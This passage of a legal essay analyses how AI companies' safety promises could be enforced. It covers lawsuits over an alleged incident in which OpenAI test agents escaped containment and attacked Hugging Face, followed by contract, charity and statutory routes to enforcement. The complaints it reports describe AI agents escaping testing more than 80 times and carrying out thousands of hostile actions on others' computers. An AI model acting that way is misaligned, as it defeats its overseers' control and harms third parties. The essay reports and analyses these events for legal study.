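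The claim is also difficult on the merits, because LASST has to show that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". California's AB 316, a 2025 law, bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but removing that defence does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. Evidence that staff had seen agents escape before and kept running the test would help LASST much more.

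LASST wants an injunction that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access. The law already forbids this, so the injunction would mainly let a judge punish OpenAI for contempt if it happened again. LASST also wants the court to forbid "unlawful or unfair business practices" in general, a phrase at least as vague as the order for a "reasonable" security programme that the judges refused to enforce against LabMD. The injunction would apply whether or not OpenAI had ever promised to contain its agents. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Axios that he hopes the injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

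OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "a serious incident" but said that the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

### A suit to stop five companies

Four non-profits went much further on November 12, when they asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The non-profits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyers include LASST and its law firm, Gerstein Harrow.

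This suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs object to five practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying models so advanced that they could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
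- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain.

They argue that this conduct is also a public nuisance. As private plaintiffs, they too will have to show lost money or property.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 10, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, so that keeping their safety promises would not be enough. They do not ask the companies to keep those promises.

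The warnings are useful evidence that the companies foresaw the danger. But if plaintiffs use them this way, a company whose lawyers fear such suits may publish fewer warnings, and the public would then know less about the risks.

The plaintiffs' greatest difficulty is probably the size of the order they seek. California judges may refuse an injunction under this law if it would draw them into complex questions of economic policy, and a freeze on frontier AI at five companies would do so. It would also be hard to say which future models the order covered. The hacking claims are narrower and resemble LASST's, so a judge might let those proceed and dismiss the rest. Meta declined to comment when the groups sued, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

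### What California has claimed

Four days later, on November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in the same court. He did not need to show that the state had lost money or property, because Proposition 64's requirement does not apply to public prosecutors.

In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

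Bonta does not appear to be suing on his October 2025 agreement with OpenAI. The complaint's caption cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, and its introduction, which summarises the state's grievances, does not mention the agreement or allege a breach of contract.

He had good reasons to choose other claims. Only the Foundation signed the agreement, but he can sue both organisations under the two statutes. The agreement's safety terms mostly concern who makes decisions and what they may consider, so he would have needed evidence of the board's deliberations. A contract claim also would not have brought civil penalties. But without one, the case may never establish what the agreement requires, which would matter to a Californian hoping to enforce it.

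Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that Bonta wants an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if each of the 80 losses of control counted, or about $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack did. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a misleading statement reached, which could produce a far larger figure. Penalties go to public funds, so the victims would have to bring their own claims.

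The nuisance claim requires interference with a right that the whole community shares. Traditional examples include a blocked highway and a polluted river. Officials have since used the doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed success. Bonta would have to persuade the court that the safety of connected computers is such a right and that the danger continues. If he succeeds, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whether or not the company had promised to.

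Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also said it takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta on industry-wide safety standards. Claiming unequal treatment is legally risky, though it may win sympathy. If every lab knew that agents could behave this way, it is easier to prove that OpenAI should have expected it.

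In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT, with ten counts that included deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14.

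### When a safety promise is misleading

OpenAI's safety promises matter more to another part of Bonta's case, in which he alleges that the company misled users and the public by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Headwaters Wire reports that he also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. A prosecutor can use that framework as evidence of deception even though nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it as a contract.

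This kind of claim works best against statements about the present. "We test our models in a secure environment" is false if the environment is not secure. A promise such as "We will test every dangerous model" is harder to challenge, because a company that meant to keep it and later changed its mind did not necessarily mislead anyone when it spoke. The Federal Trade Commission has taken a similar approach to companies that break their published privacy policies. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on October 14 the commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

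A court that finds deception can forbid the misleading statements. It may also order changes to the underlying conduct, but a company can often comply by correcting what it says. OpenAI could most easily avoid a future claim by promising less or adding more qualifications. By contrast, it cannot escape a contractual promise to its investor by putting a warning on its website.

Private plaintiffs can also sue over deception, but they generally have to show that they relied on the statement and lost money or property as a result. A business that paid for a model because OpenAI had described its testing as secure might recover some of the price. The patient at the hospital that criminals attacked never bought anything from OpenAI and may never have read a word it published, so deception law would not help her. She would have to sue for negligence. The company's promise might help show what precautions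 it considered reasonable, but it would not by itself create a duty to her.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

OpenAI's non-profit has a duty to use its assets for its charitable purpose, with or without an agreement with a state. This duty comes closer than consumer law to making a promise to the public enforceable, but it applies only to developers that are charities or controlled by one, so Google and Meta have no comparable duty.

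State attorneys general are the main enforcers of a charity's duties because a charity benefits the public as a whole. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* argues that Attorney General Bonta can make OpenAI transfer billions of dollars in charitable assets to other non-profits. Its example is the California Wellness Foundation, which exists because earlier officials insisted that charitable assets stay in public hands. That foundation received its original endowment when Health Net, a non-profit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the early 1990s.

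Under California's corporations code, a charity's officers and directors can also sue over a breach of its charitable trust, as can people with a contractual or property interest in the assets. The attorney general can authorise someone else to sue too. Directors are the most promising of these plaintiffs for AI safety because they can see the evidence. But OpenAI's Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so a court might apply Delaware's rules on which of its directors can sue.

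Courts in many states also allow someone with a "special interest" in a charity to sue. These plaintiffs usually belong to a small, well-defined group that the charity exists to serve. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), elderly women who qualified for a place in a charitable home in Washington, D.C. could challenge its trustees' plan to close it. The court stressed that few people qualified and that the plan threatened the benefit the charity offered them. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so a member of the public has the same interest in it as everyone else, not a special one.

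Donors usually have no right to sue either, unless they reserved one when they gave the money. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, tried to overcome this rule by arguing that the company had accepted his money for a non-profit mission and then abandoned it. The case went to trial in federal court in the spring of 2026. In May, a jury decided that he had sued too late, The Sacramento Bee reported, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

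Time limits could be an even greater problem for the public. Many run from when the plaintiff learned of the wrong, or should have, and OpenAI announced its main structural changes publicly. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, much longer than most private plaintiffs have.

Musk's case still helped people who could not have brought it themselves, because it put the 2019 contract with Microsoft in the public record and members of OpenAI's boards had to testify about how they supervise safety. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition drew on the case when it asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip company, and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. But the public got this evidence only because Musk, a very rich competitor, had his own grievance and could pay for a trial.

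### SB 53 and the published framework

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the closest thing to a law that enforces AI companies' safety promises. It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain safety incidents to the state. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

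Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and SB 53 gives the public no claim of its own. It protects certain employees who report dangers, and they can sue if their employer retaliates, but winning such a suit would not make the company carry out a missed test.

A private plaintiff might try to use the Unfair Competition Law to get around this limit. If the law requires a company to follow its framework, breaking the framework is arguably an "unlawful" business practice, and a plaintiff who lost money because of the breach could ask for an injunction. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base such a claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it directly. A company would answer that the legislature deliberately left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general. Drug manufacturers won with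 a similar argument in *Astra*, where they said clinics could not use a contract to enforce a federal statute. The plaintiff's argument is reasonable because the restriction in SB 53 applies to suits for penalties, but it would not help members of the public who have lost nothing.

The caption of Bonta's complaint over the Hugging Face attack does not cite SB 53, possibly because the framework OpenAI published to comply with that law mostly covers released models, while the attack came from experimental models in testing. The promise to monitor those models was in the older, voluntary document. If that is why Bonta left SB 53 out, OpenAI's choice of what to put in each document affected which law he could use.

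In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company had not put in place. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the violation. The company considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

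In a contract case, a judge would decide which reading was right, and some courts would resolve a real ambiguity against the party that wrote the text. The Midas Project could not ask for such a ruling under SB 53. It could only publish its argument and urge the attorney general to act. OpenAI could also rewrite the sentence for its next model.

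## Naming members of the public as beneficiaries

The Midas Project could not ask a judge what OpenAI's framework required because neither SB 53 nor any contract gave it the right to do so. A contract can create such a right in one sentence, such as "any resident of California may enforce this clause". If an AI company and its investor include that sentence, an American judge does not have to infer from the circumstances whether they wanted the public to benefit and to sue. Section 302 of the Restatement leaves that choice to the parties, and Delaware's courts look for the parties' intent in the contract's language. Even section 313, the stricter provision for government contracts, lets a member of the public recover damages if the contract provides for them.

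Many contracts don't say whether third parties can sue to enforce them. Geis (2012) notes in *Broadcast Contracting* that American courts handle hundreds of disputes over third-party beneficiaries every year. A good number of these would probably not have begun if the contract had specified who could sue.

### England's 1999 Act

English law gives contracting parties the same freedom by statute. Section 1 of the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. An outsider may also enforce a term that "purports to confer a benefit on him", unless the contract shows that the parties intended otherwise. In *Nisshin Shipping v Cleaves* (2003), the High Court put the burden of proving that exception on the promisor. The shipbrokers could sue for their commission because the contracts promised it to them and did not show that the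 parties meant to prevent this.

In either case, the contract must expressly identify the outsider by name, as a member of a class or by description. Courts read "expressly" strictly. In *Avraamides v Colwill* (2006), the buyers of a bathroom company's business had promised to pay the company's outstanding liabilities, and a customer with a claim over defective work tried to enforce the promise. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the promise did not name or describe the people to whom the company owed money. The example clause does not mention the public, so in England the injured patient and the unharmed citizen would both lose before a judge considered what the investor wanted.

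A beneficiary need not exist when the parties sign the contract. The explanatory notes by the Lord Chancellor's Department give the examples of an unborn child, a future spouse and a company not yet incorporated. A promise to "everyone living in England" would therefore cover children born later, and one to "registered users" would cover people who joined later. These beneficiaries can ask for any remedy that a party to the contract could, including specific performance. But their right is subject to the contract's other terms, so the parties could require arbitration or rule out damages.

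Under section 2, the parties need the outsider's consent to cancel or alter the right once the outsider has told the promisor that they assent to the term, or has relied on it and the promisor knows this or should have foreseen it. Section 311 of the Restatement counts assent only if a party asked for it, but in England a citizen could prevent the company from changing their right without their consent by emailing it to accept its promise. A court can dispense with consent if, for instance, nobody can find the person, but not because the person is being unreasonable, so one citizen who refuses to consent could keep an outdated test in force for years.

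A careful lawyer would prevent this, because section 2 lets the parties reserve the power to make changes without consent, or set their own conditions for consent. The parties can also waive some of the promisor's defences. In an example from the Lord Chancellor's Department, someone buys a painting for a third person and gets the seller to agree not to hold the buyer's other debts against that person. An AI company could likewise agree to keep testing its models even if its investor missed a payment.

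The Act covers contracts with the government, but it excludes a company's constitution. If a British AI company wrote in its articles that anyone may sue to enforce its public purpose, the Act would therefore not make that provision enforceable by the public.

### The European data-transfer clauses

To comply with European law, companies already sign a standard contract that names outsiders as beneficiaries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally requires a company to provide safeguards when it sends personal data to a country whose protections the European Commission has not approved. These safeguards must include enforceable rights for data subjects, the people whom the data describe. One way to provide them is to sign the clauses in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021).

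Clause 3 lets data subjects "invoke and enforce these Clauses, as third-party beneficiaries", against the company that sends the data, the company that receives it, or both. If a French hotel chain sends its guest records to a marketing firm in India, a guest could sue the firm for using the records for a purpose the contract doesn't allow, and could claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

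The clause also lists terms that data subjects cannot enforce. Most concern only the two companies or their regulator, such as the sender's right to audit the recipient, the procedure for approving subcontractors, and the division of liability between the companies. The guest can therefore insist that the Indian firm keep the records secure, but cannot demand to inspect its servers. A safety contract could similarly let members of the public insist that a test be run, without giving them a right to enter the laboratory.

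Several other terms protect the guest's right. The companies cannot change the clauses, and the clauses override anything inconsistent in their other agreements, so a standard term excluding third-party rights would not remove the guest's right. The guest can get a free copy of the clauses on request. The companies may remove business secrets from the details they have filled in, but must summarise what they removed if the guest could not otherwise understand the document or use the right. The governing law must also recognise third-party beneficiaries. This was a problem in Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, because the privity rule still applied there. In 2021 the Irish government made regulations that let data subjects enforce the clauses there.

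The Commission's clauses have named data subjects as beneficiaries since 2001, but there is little evidence that data subjects use their rights under the clauses, and reported lawsuits based on those rights seem to be rare. The best-known dispute, over Facebook's data transfers to the United States, began when the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish regulator. The regulator eventually fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion in 2023.

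One reason is that the GDPR lets people complain to a regulator and sue for compensation, so they seldom need the contract. The public has no equivalent statute for most AI safety promises, so a contractual right might matter more for them. But companies accept clause 3 because refusing it can make their data transfers unlawful, so their acceptance shows that they can tolerate such a term, not that they would offer one voluntarily.

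### Workers in supply chains

A working group of the American Bar Association's business law section considered giving similar rights to factory workers when it drafted model clauses for companies that buy goods abroad, but decided against it. The clauses are not the association's official position.

The first version, published in Business Law Today as *Human Rights Protections in International Supply Chains*, treated workers' claims mostly as a risk to the buyer. Citing *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, it listed suits by third-party beneficiaries among the liabilities a buyer should reduce, and it included disclaimers to help do so.

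The second version, *Balancing Buyer and Supplier Responsibilities* (2021), gives workers a larger role. A supplier that breaks the human rights standards must show that the people affected, or their representatives, helped write the plan for putting things right. They must also help decide whether the supplier has carried out the plan. But the contract still disclaims third-party rights. According to a note, everyone harmed could "ideally" enforce it, but there are "significant commercial and practical obstacles".

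The same note includes alternative wording for companies that disagree, written by Corporate Accountability Lab, a human rights group. Under this wording, people directly affected by the supplier's activities, including workers, landowners and people who live nearby, are intended beneficiaries and can sue in any court with jurisdiction. It can cover the buyer's obligations as well as the supplier's. If Wal-Mart had taken on duties of its own and adopted this wording, the workers in *Doe* could have sued it for breaching those duties.

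The working group wanted to protect workers and had suitable language available, but it left enforcement rights out of the standard text. That is fairly strong evidence that ordinary commercial buyers would resist such rights.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for an AI contract that benefits everyone is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). It suggests that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, and that they make the promise before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. In its illustration, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company that earned $5 trillion in profits in 2060 would owe about $488 billion.

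The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, published a longer version in 2020 that considers whether the promise would be binding. The organisation that distributes the money could supply consideration by promising something in return, such as publicising the gift. Even without consideration, American courts often enforce pledges to charity. The distributor would then hold the contractual right to the money.

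The public's rights would mostly be against the distributor. The Future of Humanity Institute suggests letting "some or all individuals" challenge how the distributor manages the money. One of the institute's designs is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. A farmer in Kenya could then complain that the trustees had wasted the money, but the trustees would ordinarily be the ones to sue the company if it never paid.

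The institute also worries that a company with such profits would be one of the world's most powerful organisations and could defeat or evade legal challenges. Its suggestions include choosing courts that can reliably enforce their orders and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees.

Later work on the proposal found more weaknesses. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a series its author shelved in 2023, concludes that English courts would probably award the distributor too little in damages and in many situations would not order the company to perform. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* asks how to stop a company from transferring its technology to an innocent buyer who can then keep it. A company could avoid a safety test in a similar way, by selling the untested model to a firm that never signed the contract. None of these proposals would give the public a right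 to enforce a safety test, but their designs are useful for drafting such a right.

### Redrafting the example clause

A version of the example clause that the public could enforce might have seven terms, with schedules that set the threshold, describe the tests and list several approved laboratories:

1. The company shall not release a model above the threshold until an approved laboratory has completed the tests. It shall not transfer an untested model to anyone who has not accepted this clause.
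2. Any protected person may enforce this clause, whatever the rest of the contract provides.
3. A protected person may seek an order to perform this clause and, if successful, reasonable legal costs, but not damages. This does not limit claims outside the contract.
4. Before suing, a protected person must give the company written notice and five working days to withdraw the model. Notice is unnecessary if the company has published the model's weights or announced that it will.
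5. Suits must go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the company shall not move them to a federal court.
6. The company shall publish this clause on signing. Before every release, it shall publish the model's score against the threshold and, if the model needed testing, the laboratory's name and a summary of its report.
7. The parties may weaken or cancel this clause only by publishing the change 90 days before it takes effect. No change applies to a model already above the threshold, and the investor's default does not release the company.

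The ban on transfers resembles a rule in the European clauses, under which a recipient of personal data can generally pass it on abroad only if the next recipient accepts the clauses or the data stays protected in some other way. The ban makes it harder for the company to escape its promises through a sale, but it also shrinks the market for its models, since some buyers will refuse to sign.

The definition of a "protected person" is the hardest choice. The table compares three possibilities.

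| | Everyone | Residents near a facility | Users of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible definition | Any living person | Anyone living within five miles of a named data centre | Anyone with an account on the day of the release |
| Proof of membership | None needed | An address | An account record |
| Does it match the danger? | Yes, since a dangerous model could hurt anyone | Only if the danger is local | Partly, since many victims may never have used the model |
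| Would it cover the patient and the citizen? | Both | Only if they live nearby | Only if they have accounts |
| Main drawback | Hardest for a company to accept | Leaves out nearly everyone at risk | The company can close accounts, and its terms of use may require arbitration |

Residents would be suitable beneficiaries of a promise about the noise or exhaust from a data centre's gas turbines, and users of a promise about the product, such as one to keep their conversations private. For a promise to test dangerous models, only a class that includes everyone would cover all the people at risk.

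That class is less extravagant than it sounds because the clause rules out damages. If a million users could each claim $1,000, the company would owe $1 billion, but a $2 million laboratory test costs the same whether one person demands it or a million do. Limiting the remedy also has drawbacks. The patient recovers nothing under the contract and has to rely on negligence or some other claim. The company might also skip the test, since at worst it would have to run the test later and pay the plaintiff's lawyers. The term on legal costs matters because American litigants usually pay their own, and few people would spend $300,000 on a lawsuit that benefits everyone else just as much.

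Notice gives the company a chance to correct an honest mistake without going to court. Business Law Today observes that many supply-chain violations may be record-keeping problems, and that suppliers may find a contract easier to accept if it allows time to fix them. Delay is more dangerous with AI models, because criminals could use an untested model during the five-day notice period. A longer period would make the clause almost useless. For published weights, even one day would be too long, since nobody can recall the copies.

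Choosing one court makes suits easier to coordinate, and a California state court avoids the federal requirement of constitutional standing. But a plaintiff in Ohio, for example, would need a lawyer in San Francisco. Corporate Accountability Lab's wording, which allows suits in any court with jurisdiction, is more convenient for plaintiffs but exposes the company to many cases at once. Arbitration might be quicker than either, but the public would learn less from it.

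Without the published results, hardly anyone could tell whether the company had broken its promise. The company has to publish scores for models below the threshold too, because otherwise it could avoid scrutiny by deciding privately that a model was safe. Rivals may learn something about the model even from a summary, and a detailed one could help criminals. A company that knows the public will read the report may also choose the most lenient laboratory on the list.

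The restriction on amendments stops the company from buying its way out of its promise once it has a dangerous model ready to sell. The restriction could also bind the company to a test that new research has discredited, although the parties could replace the test with a better one at any time. The company would also lose some leverage over an investor who stopped paying, and would probably want more money at the start to make up for it.

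### Objections to the redrafted clause

Perhaps no company would sign a contract that names members of the public as beneficiaries. The Future of Humanity Institute answers the same objection to the Windfall Clause by pointing out that a distant obligation is cheap. It calculates that for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the promise would cost about $649 million in today's terms. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. In return, the company would gain goodwill from customers, staff and governments.

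Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of companies racing to build powerful AI. In the model, companies gain from joining a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions, and they join more often when the race is more dangerous. But a company pays under a windfall clause only after it has made a fortune, whereas a promise to test its systems delays the company during the race. The model is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would accept the redrafted clause.

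The argument about distant obligations also depends on timing. A company might accept a testing clause when no model is near the threshold, but the leading developers may now be too close for the promise to seem a small burden, as OpenAI's trouble with its Astra model suggests. They are most likely to accept the clause from someone with unusual bargaining power, such as an attorney general who can block a restructuring or a hospital group that will not buy untested models.

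Competition law is a smaller obstacle. *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises companies not to publicise a Windfall Clause loudly or urge rivals to adopt one, because a regulator might treat widespread adoption as an illegal understanding between competitors. The paper describes this outcome as unlikely. The redrafted clause has to be public to work, so a cautious company might consult the regulator before publishing it.

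Even a company willing to name the public as beneficiaries would worry that a competitor could pay someone to sue the week before an important release, since a short delay might be worth far more to the competitor than the legal fees. The contract could exclude competitors and anyone they fund, and require plaintiffs to disclose who is paying. It could also make the laboratory's certificate conclusive unless there is evidence of fraud, so that a company that had run the test could end the case in a day. But that would also protect a dishonest company that had found a careless laboratory. If the company has skipped the test, the plaintiff's motives matter much less, because the public benefits from the court's order whoever paid for the lawsuit.

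Several people might also sue at once and obtain contradictory orders. Justice Ginsburg had a similar fear about suits by the clinics in *Astra*. Sending all the suits to a single court removes most of this danger, since one judge can hear them together. A harder problem is that American courts do not normally bind people to a judgment in a case they took no part in, so after one plaintiff loses, another could bring the same claim. The contract could give people the right to sue only on the condition that the first final judgment about a model binds everyone. But the company might then arrange for a friendly plaintiff to sue first and lose. Publishing each suit and giving others two weeks to join would make that more difficult.

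If a contract leaves open whether members of the public can sue, the size of that class is a reason to doubt that the parties meant to let them all do so. It is a much weaker reason to ignore a term that plainly lets them sue. Some lawyers would object that a class containing everyone is not a class, and English trust law offers some support. In 1986, a court struck down a trust for the roughly 2.5 million inhabitants of West Yorkshire, partly because the class was too large for the trust to be workable. But trustees have to decide who gets what, whereas nobody has to divide a safety test among its beneficiaries. A court can also tell who belongs to the class, because it includes every human being.

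Finally, naming the citizen as a beneficiary does not guarantee him constitutional standing. A contract cannot expand the federal courts' constitutional power, and after *TransUnion* they may decide that an untested release has not injured him. The redrafted clause avoids this problem by sending him to a California state court, but it would help him much less in a state whose courts follow the federal standing rules. Paying users would have the best chance there, because they could argue that they are paying for a tested model and receiving an untested one. A citizen without an account could not argue this, because he has lost no money.

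## Giving the right to enforce to a representative

A company unwilling to let 340 million people enforce a safety promise might let one organisation do it for them. A consumer group, a union or a foundation set up for the purpose could hold the right to enforce the example clause. It could hire staff who understand a laboratory's report, and it could read confidential material that the company would not make public. With a single enforcer, the company would not face contradictory lawsuits. The organisation could also agree to sensible changes, such as replacing a laboratory that has closed.

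Appointing a representative also spreads the cost of suing. No single citizen would pay for a $300,000 lawsuit, but if one body sues for everybody, the cost is less than a tenth of a cent per American. But everyone's protection then depends on a single organisation, which may be short of money, timid or too friendly with the company.

### Four legal forms

In the simplest arrangement, the representative signs the contract alongside the investor, and the company makes its promise to both. The representative then has to prove only that there was a contract and that the company broke it. The representative does not have to pay for the promise, because American law lets the investor's money serve as consideration for a promise to both. In England, the three could sign a deed, which needs no consideration.

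A named beneficiary is not a party to the contract, so it must prove that the company and the investor meant it to benefit and to be able to sue. One plain sentence in the contract can settle this. The company and the investor should also ask the beneficiary to assent in writing on the day they sign, because its right then vests under section 311 and they cannot later change their minds.

A trustee owns the right to enforce the promise but holds it for other people. English lawyers used trusts to get around privity long before the 1999 Act. In *Les Affréteurs Réunis v Walford* (1919), a shipbroker recovered his commission on the theory that the charterers held the shipowners' promise on trust for him. A trustee must prove that somebody intended to create a trust and whom it was meant to benefit. If the trustee refuses to sue, the beneficiaries can usually bring the claim themselves and add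 the trustee as a defendant.

An agent acts for people who already have rights, and must prove that each of them authorised it. Twelve hospitals could appoint one lawyer to enforce a company's promises to them. The European data-transfer clauses similarly let a non-profit represent people whose data a company has sent abroad. But an agent cannot represent people who have never heard of the arrangement.

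| Form | Whose loss counts? | Can the company and the investor drop the promise alone? | Could it act for the whole public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-signatory | Its own | No | Yes |
| Named beneficiary | Its own | Yes, until its right vests | Yes |
| Trustee | The beneficiaries' | Not if the trustee holds the promise | Doubtful, unless the trust is charitable or a statute allows it |
| Agent | That of the people who appointed it | Depends on those people's rights | No |

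### A plaintiff that has lost nothing

A consumer group that signs the example clause loses no money when the company skips the test, so it could win its case and receive only a token sum. The House of Lords dealt with this problem in *Beswick v Beswick* (1967). Peter Beswick, a coal merchant, had transferred his business to his nephew, who promised to pay him a weekly sum for life and then £5 a week to his widow. After Peter died, the nephew paid her once and stopped.

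Privity prevented the widow from suing for herself, but she could sue as the administrator of her husband's estate because he had been a party to the contract. The nephew argued that he owed the estate only nominal damages, since his failure to pay her had not made it any poorer. The judges ordered him to make the payments because they thought it would be unjust to let him keep the business and pay only a token sum.

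The consumer group relates to the public much as the estate did to the widow. American courts also treat a promisee's lack of provable loss as a reason to order performance. But a judge will grant an order to pay £5 a week more readily than an order to test an AI model, because the payment order needs no supervision.

The other solution is for the contract to set a sum that the company must pay if it breaks its promise. American courts enforce such a term if the amount is reasonable, given the likely or actual loss and how hard the loss would be to prove, but they don't enforce a penalty. The company would argue that any large sum is a penalty when the plaintiff has lost nothing, so the contract should explain whose losses the sum represents. If an untested release would lead 50 hospitals to spend $200,000 each on emergency security, $10 million is a defensible estimate. English courts are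 more flexible and ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in performance. A body that exists to protect the public has such an interest even if it loses no money.

### The Bangladesh Accord

The best evidence that a representative can enforce a safety promise comes from the clothing industry. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with trade unions. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* lists the original signatories as 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed. The agreement covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that later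 represented the federations.

The brands promised to make their suppliers accept inspections and complete repairs by set deadlines. They also had to negotiate prices and other terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, factory workers had lost because the retailer had not made their employers any promise that the workers could enforce. The Accord avoided that problem because the brands made their promises directly to the unions. Wal-Mart did not sign the Accord and joined a rival programme that had no unions as parties.

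Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) reproduces the clause on disputes. A complaint went first to a seven-member steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then take the case to binding arbitration. A court in the losing party's home country could enforce the award, where applicable under the New York Convention, a treaty most countries have joined. A union could obtain an award against a Swedish or American brand without relying on the courts of Bangladesh.

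IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands in 2016. According to Just Style's *Record settlement reached in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, they alleged that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time or offered terms that made the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases. The arbitrators unanimously let both cases proceed to a decision on the merits, but the brands settled before one was reached.

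The first settlement came in December 2017. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Settlement agreement reached with one fashion brand in arbitration case* (2017) reported that the settlement made "substantial funds" available for repairs, but gave no figure. The second, on January 17, 2018, was worth $2.3 million. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) said $2 million of this would go towards repairs at more than 150 factories, which is an average of at most about $13,300 each. The remaining $300,000 went to the unions' fund for supporting supply-chain workers, according to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). Together, the settlements covered well over 200 factories.

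The settlement money went mainly to the repairs the brands had promised to make possible, so the result was closer to performance than to compensation. But because both brands settled, no arbitrator had to decide what a union could recover for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. The settlements also kept the brands' names secret, so a worker in one of the factories could learn that some company had broken its promise but could not find out which one.

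The cases took more than a year, even with a 21-day first stage. That delay may be tolerable when a factory needs a fire door, because the factory will still be there when the case ends, but an AI company can release several models in a year. The unions also had members in the factories, income from dues and, as IndustriALL acknowledged, free lawyers, whereas the people an untested model threatens have no such organisation.

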